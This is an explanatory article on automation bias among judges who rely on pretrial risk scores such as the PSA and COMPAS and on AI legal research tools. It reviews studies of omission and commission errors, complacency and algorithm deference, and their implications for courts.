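# Automation bias in judicial decision-making: omission and commission errors when judges rely on AI recommendations

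## The AI tools judges use and what they leave to the judge

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching and checking carefully. A judge who does this can make an omission error, by missing something relevant that the software did not flag, or a commission error, by acting on something the software got wrong. Two kinds of software matter most in court. The first produces a risk score, a number or category estimating how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. The second is a research tool, which finds, summarises or drafts legal material, usually with a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Both are aids, meaning automated tools that give a judge information, a score, a recommendation or a draft.

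Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft, and a judge must decide whether to release him before trial. He already had another charge pending, has one misdemeanor conviction, and missed a court date last year. The judge has a short report with two scores on a scale of one to six and a suggested set of release conditions.

A judge in a civil case who is unsure what a statute requires can type the question into a research tool and get back a few paragraphs with citations, written in the style of a judicial opinion and ready to paste into an order. Some judges already use such tools in open court. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference he had recently used one mid-hearing to research a question that came up.

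### How a risk score is made

The report on the 22-year-old follows the format of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which an American philanthropy, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, developed and offers to courts for free. By May 2019, Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah used it statewide, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019). Its developers collected 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 jurisdictions and kept about half, all for people whom courts had released before trial. They looked for the facts that best predicted three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. They chose nine, all about the defendant's age, current case or criminal record. Interview questions about work, family or drug use did not improve the predictions, so the developers left them out.

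Each fact earns points. With the weights in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), anyone can work out the man's totals by hand:

| Recorded fact | Points, failure to appear | Points, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | not counted | 2 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
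| Total | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 |

Software converts each total to the scale of one to six. A third total, out of seven, determines whether the report carries a warning flag for violence. The pending charge accounts for three of the man's seven points in the new-arrest total, although it may end in an acquittal.

The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each fact is associated with a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability of a new arrest, the method fits the equation log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* is a recorded fact and each *b* is its weight. The odds ratio, *e*ᵇ, is the factor by which the odds of arrest multiply when the fact is present. The PSA's developers rounded the odds ratios to simple points to make scoring easy. The score only approximates the fitted equation, because odds ratios multiply and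 points add.

The PSA's scores are predictions, and the advice comes from a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid in which each jurisdiction matches scores to conditions of release. Local officials must write this matrix before they start using the PSA, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports courts using the tool. Two counties can therefore give the same man the same scores but different recommendations. A judge who treats the recommended conditions as a statistical finding is mistaken, because local policy determines which conditions go with which scores.

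COMPAS, the other well-known instrument, is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It draws on more of a person's life, including criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation (R Street Institute, 2023). The company has published little about the formula. COMPAS gives each person a decile score, a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group that each agency chooses with guidance from Northpointe. A score of 8 means that a person falls in the eighth tenth of that group, such as a jail population, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. According to the blogger pmbaumgartner, in *The Impact of Model Output Transformations on ROC*, the company labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 or more high.

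Calling both instruments AI, as people often do, gives the wrong idea of how they work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS also suggest that it uses something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working exception, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. More complex methods help when the data are rich, as with images or text, but a risk score has only a handful of inputs.

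### False positives, false negatives and the AUC

A prediction is useful to a court only once someone chooses a cut-off, the score at which a person counts as high risk. Any cut-off produces two kinds of mistake. False positives are people counted as high risk who would not have been arrested again or missed court, and false negatives are people counted as lower risk who would have.

In the PSA's own development data, 10% of released people with a new-arrest score of 1 were arrested again before trial, compared with 30% at a score of 4, 48% at 5 and 55% at 6. If a court treats only a 6 as a prediction of arrest, 45 of every 100 people with that score are false positives. Lowering the threshold to 5 identifies more of the people who would be arrested, but 52 of every 100 people it adds are false positives. Violence is rarer and harder to predict, and 11.1% of people at the top of the violence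 scale were arrested for a violent offence. The right threshold depends on how many needless detentions a community will accept to prevent one new arrest, which statistics cannot settle.

The two mistakes also differ in whether anyone finds out about them. The error is on record when a judge releases a man with a low score and police arrest him again, but if she detains a man with a high score, no one can observe that he would have stayed out of trouble if released.

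Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare instruments without picking a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because, if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but cannot identify who is more likely to reoffend.

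Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. That is clearly better than chance. But if each person who had the predicted outcome is paired with one who did not, the instruments rank 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. The criminal justice agency DCJS found an AUC in the same range, 0.71, when it validated COMPAS for people on probation. In that study, 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium-risk group and 53.8% of the high-risk group were arrested again, so nearly half of the people labelled high risk were not.

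An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Few validation studies report a measure of calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual rates (for example, whether about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% fail).

### How a research tool produces an answer

A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Unless its makers add a search step, it does not look up sources. It can generate a case name, volume number and year that look exactly like a citation but correspond to no decision. This is the best-known form of hallucination, which is output that is invented or misstated but reads as fact. One federal judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases in the memo were fake.

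Products made for lawyers add the search step, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns the user's question into a search of a legal database and ranks the passages it finds. It then gives the model the top passages along with the question, and the model generates an answer with citations to them. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges in Pakistan that works this way on the country's statutes and rulings.

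Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. It can attribute a holding to a court that held something else, or cite a real case for a proposition the case does not support. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites an evaluation, co-authored by Ho, that found hallucinations in 17 to 33% of answers from leading legal research products. Vendors have changed their products since, so the range is a poor guide to the error rate of any current release. The finding still refutes the claim that adding a search step would eliminate fabricated authority.

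The search step can also miss a relevant passage, which then never reaches the model, and the finished answer doesn't show that anything is missing. In August 2026 Ho and Martin used a Westlaw tool to compare several states' open meetings laws. The tool gave no answer for Tennessee, which has such a law, and for Pennsylvania it analysed a statute on municipal pension funding instead. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, did better on at least seven of ten states, though it left out Tennessee's penalties.

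Ho and Martin's other test produced an omission that, unlike the blank beside Tennessee, no reader of the result could have noticed. They had Claude Fable 5 work as an agent, running its own searches and downloads, on a federal rule that had drawn 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes it produced a structured memo with quotations and precise citations. They discovered only by going through its search log that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search.

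### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the American federal courts. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. The most widely used were Westlaw's AI research features (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%).

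Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. Only 1.8% of the judges used AI to draft documents that go into the case file, such as orders and opinions, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions. Reported use of AI for research was higher among the judges' staff (39.8%) than among the judges themselves, and some judges did not know how their clerks used it. AI output may therefore reach a judge in a clerk's memo without being labeled as such.

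These numbers are less reliable than they look. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges answered, and if those interested in AI were more likely to answer, the true share of users is lower. The answers are also slightly inconsistent. When asked what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the tools.

Evidence from state courts is more limited. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), about half of the judges and law clerks surveyed use AI for legal research, but the survey had only 116 respondents across all court jobs, and Thomson Reuters sells such tools. In the institute's survey a year earlier, 17% of 443 respondents said their court was using generative AI, according to LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises*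 (2025). The earlier question was about the court's use and the later one was about the respondent's own, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth.

The federal survey's list of tools does not include risk scores, and there seems to be no national count of the judges who receive them. A judge's own preference matters less for risk scores than for ChatGPT, because a state or county adopts the PSA and judges then receive its report with the case file.

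### What stays with the judge

A risk score leaves out most of what a judge can learn about the person in front of her. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may use only administrative records of adult cases. They exclude juvenile history, anything the person tells them, and any charge from another state whose status they cannot establish. Some rules have odd results. If a man awaiting trial for a violent offence misses a hearing and prosecutors charge him with bail jumping, the bail jumping becomes the current offence, and the PSA no longer counts the current offence as violent. The manual calls for staff to tell the judge about the original charge separately.

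Judges also have information that no database holds, such as a sign of remorse or a gang tattoo. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that fatigue and a defendant's demeanour also influence judges and may predict nothing. A sentencing judge has purposes besides prediction, such as deterrence and retribution, and a probability of arrest has no bearing on them.

A judge who uses an AI research tool still has to decide which law governs the case, whether a precedent fits its facts, and what reasons to give the losing side. Five judges and a computer scientist who is also a lawyer wrote guidelines for American courts, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines hold that judges remain solely responsible for everything issued in their name and must verify any work AI contributed to.

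Verification means checking a tool's output against a source that does not depend on the tool. A judge can verify a drafted order by reading every case it cites, but she cannot look up whether the 22-year-old will come back to court. She can, however, check the inputs to his scores. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) oblige courts to print the result for each of the nine factors beside the scores, so she can compare those results with his record and ask his lawyer whether the missed court date is really his.

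## What automation bias is and how it arises

The concept of automation bias comes from research on pilots. In the 1990s, the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens to people's attention when a computer monitors an aircraft for them. In 1998, they and two colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that come from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) still starts from this wording.

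A cue is anything the aid shows its user, such as a warning, a score, a recommended bail condition or a paragraph with citations. The absence of a warning is also a cue, because someone who expects the aid to flag problems will assume there are none when it flags nothing. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as "if the tool cites a case, the case exists". Shortcuts save work and usually give the right answer, and using one can be reasonable when checking takes a lot of time or effort and the aid is rarely wrong.

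In the definition, the shortcut replaces a search for information, so automation bias requires contrary evidence that a search could have found. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this requirement as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly contradict it may show automation bias, but a pilot who does the same when nothing contradicts it has only made a mistake. By that test, a judge who accepts a false report of a missed court date may show automation bias if the defendant's own record disproves it, but not if neither the file nor the lawyers could have revealed the error.

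*Automation*, Skitka's final report on several years of work with NASA, defines the two errors more precisely. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

A miss counts as an omission error only if the aid caused it. A judge can overlook a relevant statute in a library as well as in a research tool. To show that an aid causes misses, an experimenter has to also test people without the aid on the same events.

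### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka made that comparison with 80 undergraduates and a NASA program that simulates some of the work of flying an airliner. Each student worked alone through eight trials of a little over eight minutes. A joystick task ran throughout and took most of their attention. Students also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, a gauge entered its red zone, or three gauges did so together. There were 100 of these events in total.

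Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events on the screen and recommended a response. It was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and on another six gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of error and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they had no reason to believe the aid over a gauge.

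| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students missed almost none of the six events, so the events were not hard to notice. The aided students missed about 41% of them, even though Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing. (Her discussion gives their accuracy on these events as 65%. The mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%, and only the mean fits the total of 88.67.)

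Commission errors were even more common. Of the 39 aided students in this analysis, nine followed all six wrong directives and only one followed none.

Yet the aided students did better overall. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. Someone who evaluated the aid only by total accuracy would have recommended it and missed the new errors. An aid that made many more than twelve errors in 100 events could have left the students worse off than no aid.

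Skitka also asked the students after the task what they had thought of the aid. On average, they believed it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. For commission errors the correlation was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44). Because the students answered after the task, these correlations cannot establish that the attitudes caused the errors. Some students may have described their attitude to fit what they had just done.

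We can infer little about courts from the size of these effects, because the students earned course credit, had ten seconds to react to a gauge, and were steering with one hand. But the design of the comparison carries over. Two groups face the same events, one with an aid that is sometimes wrong in a known way and the other with no aid.

### Three routes to a commission error

Suppose a research tool cites a real case for a rule that the case rejects, and the judge puts the rule in her order. She may never have opened the case. She may have opened it, understood that it rejects the rule, and accepted the tool's reading anyway, which is discounting, or giving contradicting evidence too little weight. Or she may have looked at the right page without taking in what it says. The order looks the same each time, but requiring judges to open every cited case would prevent only the first error.

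Skitka tried to find out whether people fail to check a computer's advice or check it and then discount what they find. She gave written scenarios to 200 other students in three studies. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Students made 18 choices between the two engines. For each choice, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether an airport was near.

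She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. A general preference for automation would have given a positive average, but the average was close to zero (0.01). Students mostly picked whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. A scenario about a car with a possible engine fault (69 students) gave an average of −0.01, and one about a nuclear reactor (61 students) gave 0.04.

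People differed in ways the averages don't show. In the airliner study, the students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges by about the same amount. Skitka looked for personality traits that might explain such differences, but the weak correlations she found in one scenario did not appear in the others.

Skitka concluded from these results that people do not discount what they see, and that the commission errors in the flight task came from a failure to look. The scenarios support part of this, because the preference for the computer vanished once the contradicting information was as visible as the computer's advice. The rest of the inference has two problems. First, Skitka told the students exactly how reliable each source was, whereas in real life people may discount a gauge because they misjudge its reliability. Second, she made sure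 that every student had understood both readings before choosing. This ruled out both failing to look and looking without taking in the reading, so we cannot tell from the scenarios which of the two happened in the flight task.

The car and reactor scenarios also suggested another explanation for some of the errors, a preference for action. In these scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other recommended leaving things alone, and students tended to side with the first. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aid in the flight task typically told students to press something, so the same preference may account for part of the 3.92. It is unclear how this applies to a bail hearing, where release and detention are both actions.

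### What the click logs showed

Researchers need a record of what people looked at to distinguish looking at information from taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) collected such a record in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. They had to identify faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply and order the correct repair for each. The readings they needed stayed hidden until they clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The software logged every click, so the researchers knew whether a student had opened all the readings needed to verify a diagnosis.

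Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the faults, and a fourth group worked without one. The students trained for a full session and passed a test before they began. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the necessary readings, but the other eleven had, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. The logs showed that students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as when the aid was right.

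That pattern suggests that the eleven students were going through the motions of checking. A second experiment, with 88 students, tested the idea more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they showed. Eleven students had accepted it:

| What the student had done | Students |
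|---|---|
| Left out at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Ordinary forgetting probably does not explain the four cases, because only 4 of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering. Three of the four who had accepted it said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it had been much lower. They may have misread the value when they opened it, or read it correctly and misremembered it after committing themselves. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but in either case the aid's answer seems to have shaped what they believed they had seen.

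Discounting looks rare here, but the sample is small, with one case among eleven errors. The task also left little room for discounting, because the students knew whether each reading fitted the diagnosis. People may discount contradicting evidence more when interpreting it requires judgment.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. The change made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. The experts had already examined the tissue and formed their own view, so failure to look does not explain the 38 worse estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, meaning that people follow the aid although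 they have attended to evidence against it. In weak automation bias, people follow the aid without consulting that evidence. The students who opened the readings without taking them in do not fit either definition well.

Judges face both kinds of task. Checking whether a cited case exists is as clear-cut as reading a gauge. Deciding whether a precedent covers the facts of a case, or whether a defendant's steady job outweighs a high risk score, is closer to the pathologists' problem. On such questions, a judge who has read everything can still defer to the aid.

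### Complacency and attention

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires, which can lead to omission and commission errors. A judge who has stopped opening the cases a tool cites is complacent about every order she signs, even when the citations are correct, but she makes a commission error only when the tool is wrong.

Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. In their account, people have limited attention and withdraw some of it from whatever the automation seems to be handling. How much they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the automated aid. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and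 practice alone does not eliminate it.

This model explains why such different-looking errors tend to occur together. Students who miss an unannounced gauge event, never open a reading, or open it without taking it in have all moved their attention elsewhere. The model explains discounting less well, because someone who notices a contradiction and overrules it has paid attention.

Some of the model's claims have mixed support. According to the review's summary, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but in one of Skitka's own studies a particular kind of training reduced commission errors. It is also unclear how much the design of the aid matters. Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias with aids that recommend a specific action than with aids that only support the user's analysis. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that gave only a diagnosis, one that also recommended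 steps, and one that also carried out those steps once the student agreed. Six, seven and five of the 14 students in each group, respectively, followed the wrong diagnosis. Groups that small could hide a real difference, but these results give no reason to think that a tool that only describes the problem is safe.

Automation bias does not seem to require competing tasks either. Skitka's students also had to manage a joystick, and Manzey's had two tasks besides dealing with the faults. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, also found automation bias in single tasks such as reading electrocardiograms. In *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) gave final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system whose alerts were sometimes missing or wrong. The students made both omission and commission errors, and neither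 interruptions nor more complex prescriptions made a difference. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply. A judge reading one memo in a quiet office has fewer distractions than a pilot, but she may still be prone to automation bias.

### How checking declines

Manzey and colleagues also proposed that each time the aid is right, the user trusts it more and sees less point in checking. When she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she becomes more likely to skip the next one. Noticing a failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

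Their second experiment tested this by giving half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. In the groups with the longest sessions, students who had seen an early failure rated the aid as much less trustworthy afterwards, and their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking as thoroughly while their trust returned, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure.

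The gradual decline was harder to find. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. The laboratory session may simply have been too short to show a decline, since people use real systems for months or years. In the first experiment, students opened fewer of the merely useful readings over time, but they still opened nearly all of the ones they needed.

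If people keep checking because they notice failures, they may check less when failures are hard to notice. When a judge cites an invented case, a lawyer or an appeal court may point it out. But no one corrects a judge who detains a man because of a mistaken high risk score, so the judge has no reason to check the next score more carefully.

### Saving effort or trusting too much

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two competing explanations of automation bias. The first is that people accept an aid's answer to avoid the work of checking it, whether or not they think highly of computers. The second is that people overtrust the system, meaning they trust it more than its actual performance warrants.

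If automation bias comes from saving effort, errors should fall when checking becomes easy, but if it comes from trusting the aid too much, errors should continue even when the contradicting evidence is in plain view.

Several findings suggest that people follow automated aids to save effort. Skitka's students showed no preference for the computer once they had both sources in front of them, and in the flight task they followed an aid that they had underrated. Manzey's students did nearly all the necessary checks (97.6%) when a diagnosis took only two readings to verify, and fewer (91.1%) when they also had to intervene in the system. On these hardest checks, students whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped the most steps. However, the aided students in the flight task reported as much effort as the unaided ones and steered no better with the joystick, so any effort they saved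 did not show up in either measure.

Other findings favour trust as the explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among participants who thought the stranger was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference. Checking the advice took no effort, because participants had already studied the record and reached their own view.

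The accounts may apply to different situations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka's group found that people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow advice that contradicted the other information. All the information in those experiments was easy to obtain. In a study published in 2000, the group made it harder to obtain, and the belief mattered much less, while vigilance and effort mattered more.

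If that pattern holds in courts, errors with the two kinds of aid should have somewhat different causes. A judge has to find the cases behind a research tool's answer to check it, so effort should matter most. When a risk score appears on the same page as the facts used to calculate it, she has little to look up, so her opinion of the instrument should matter more. No experiment described here tested this with judges.

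### Students and professionals

Most of the detailed evidence comes from students. The participants in Skitka's flight and scenario studies and in both of Manzey's experiments were all students, and the prescribing study used medical students close to qualifying. They were new to the systems and their mistakes harmed nobody, so one might expect professionals to do much better.

The evidence from professionals does not support this. Skitka modelled her airliner scenario on a simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in which an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots using it complied, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Most pilots using the electronic checklist in the simulator therefore got wrong a problem that students had handled sensibly on paper,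 where both sources were described and their reliability was stated.

There is also some evidence that professionals can look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) that tracked pilots' eye movements. Some pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

Experience has no consistent effect on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study, however, more experienced pilots made more omission errors. A judge's years on the bench are therefore weak grounds for assuming she will catch an aid's mistakes.

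## When relying on an aid is a bias and when it is not

Automation bias is only one of many reasons judges follow automated aids, but some researchers use the term for any reliance on them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) defines it as a decision-maker's degree of reliance on an algorithmic recommendation, and measures it in a bail judge by the probability that she follows the PSA. By that measure, a judge who checked every score, found them all correct and followed them all would have the maximum automation bias. She would have none under the definition from aviation research, because she never let the scores replace her own search for information.

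We learn little from how often a judge follows an aid unless we also know when the aid was right. Suppose two judges each receive 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and each follows 90. One follows the 90 correct recommendations and catches every error, while the other follows 80 correct ones and all ten wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, therefore measures appropriate reliance with two rates, and these judges differ on both: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

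Even a low rate of caught errors doesn't establish automation bias, because a judge can go along with a wrong score for other reasons.

### Other reasons to follow or reject a score

| Explanation | Courtroom example | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number | A judge with $5,000 bail in mind sees a suggested $20,000 and sets $15,000 | A number she knows to be arbitrary moves her just as far |
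| Deference to advisers | A judge adopts whatever the prosecutor or probation officer recommends | She follows the same advice equally often from a person and from a program |
| Avoiding blame | A judge thinks a man is safe to release but detains him because his score is 6 | She releases him if nobody else will ever see the score |
| Selective adherence | A judge accepts a score of 5 for a Black defendant and overrides it for a white one | With the same score and similar facts, she follows it more often for one group |
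| Distrust of algorithms | A man with a low score commits a robbery, and the judge ignores scores for months | She rejects correct scores too, and would accept the same advice from a person |

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. It matters most when the decision is a number, such as a bail amount or a prison term, and it can affect a judge even if she does not think the number she saw is reliable. In automation bias, she treats the aid's output as a substitute for evidence. A single score can cause both biases.

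Distrust leads to the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even though it still outperforms the available human alternative. The paper describes algorithm appreciation as laypeople giving an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person. This is not automation bias either, since the advice may be good and nothing may contradict it.

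A judge who trusts a risk score may still override it because they know something it leaves out, such as a new job or a threat to a witness. A judge can also distrust COMPAS while accepting whatever a research tool produces.

### The same advice from an algorithm and from a person

To separate automation bias from ordinary deference, researchers can give people identical advice and change only its stated source. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that did this. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a performance score from 1 to 10, in a format that resembled a COMPAS score.

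The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. One teacher had the lowest score, a 4, but a colleague had the worst written evaluation. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. All of them read that the scores had proven 95% accurate. If people defer to algorithms in particular, more participants in the algorithm group than in the consultant group should have dismissed the teacher with the 4.

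| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scored teacher, algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest-scored teacher, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens (study 1) | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens (study 2) | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants (study 3) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In study 3, the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias. The abstract describes study 3 as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias". This refers to the prior finding of no evidence of the bias, though a reader could take it to mean that the civil servants showed it.

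The timing probably affected the civil servants, who answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected families for fraud checks with an algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of the participants mentioned the case when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked about algorithms in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference.

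These experiments are good evidence that the word "algorithm" does not by itself make people defer, at least in a single decision on paper. They are weaker evidence against automation bias. The contradicting evaluation was on the same page as the score, so nobody had to search for it, and the experiments could not detect errors made by people who fail to look. There was also no correct answer. Participants who believed the 95% figure had a decent reason to follow the score, and the large majority who overrode it may have trusted it too little.

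Finding that judges accept bad advice equally often from programs and from people does not rule out automation bias, because the definition requires an automated cue but not a preference for machines over humans. A judge who follows a program's wrong recommendation makes a commission error, even if the judge would have accepted the same advice just as readily from a probation officer. Equal rates show only that replacing the program with a person would not have helped.

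The estimates also leave some room for an effect. In the two citizen studies combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, but the margin of error is wide enough that the algorithm label could raise the odds of following the score by almost half. Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment on cooperating with strangers did find such an effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people might defer more after repeated experience with a system that performs well, which a study of a single decision cannot test.

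### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc limited this analysis to participants of Dutch descent. Among the 792 citizens, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

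That result is fragile because it is statistically significant only with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone (*p* = 0.04, against 0.08 with the usual two-sided test). Most of the gap came from the group with the consultants' scores, where the rates were 12.9% and 6.2%. In the group with the algorithm's scores, they were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the study was too small to establish that the gap really differed between the two groups.

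Among 1,203 civil servants, the pattern reversed, with 5.0% dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% the teacher with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government.

A court that looked only at how often judges follow an aid overall could miss selective adherence. If judges follow high scores more often for one group than for another, the average may still make them look appropriately independent.

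### Following a score to avoid blame

The legal scholar Harry Surden has described why a judge may read the whole file, conclude that the score is wrong, and follow it anyway. If she releases a man with a high score and he commits a crime, critics can point to a precise number in the record that she chose to ignore, whereas following the score lets her cite it in her own defense. Making the evidence easier to check would not help this judge, because she has already checked it.

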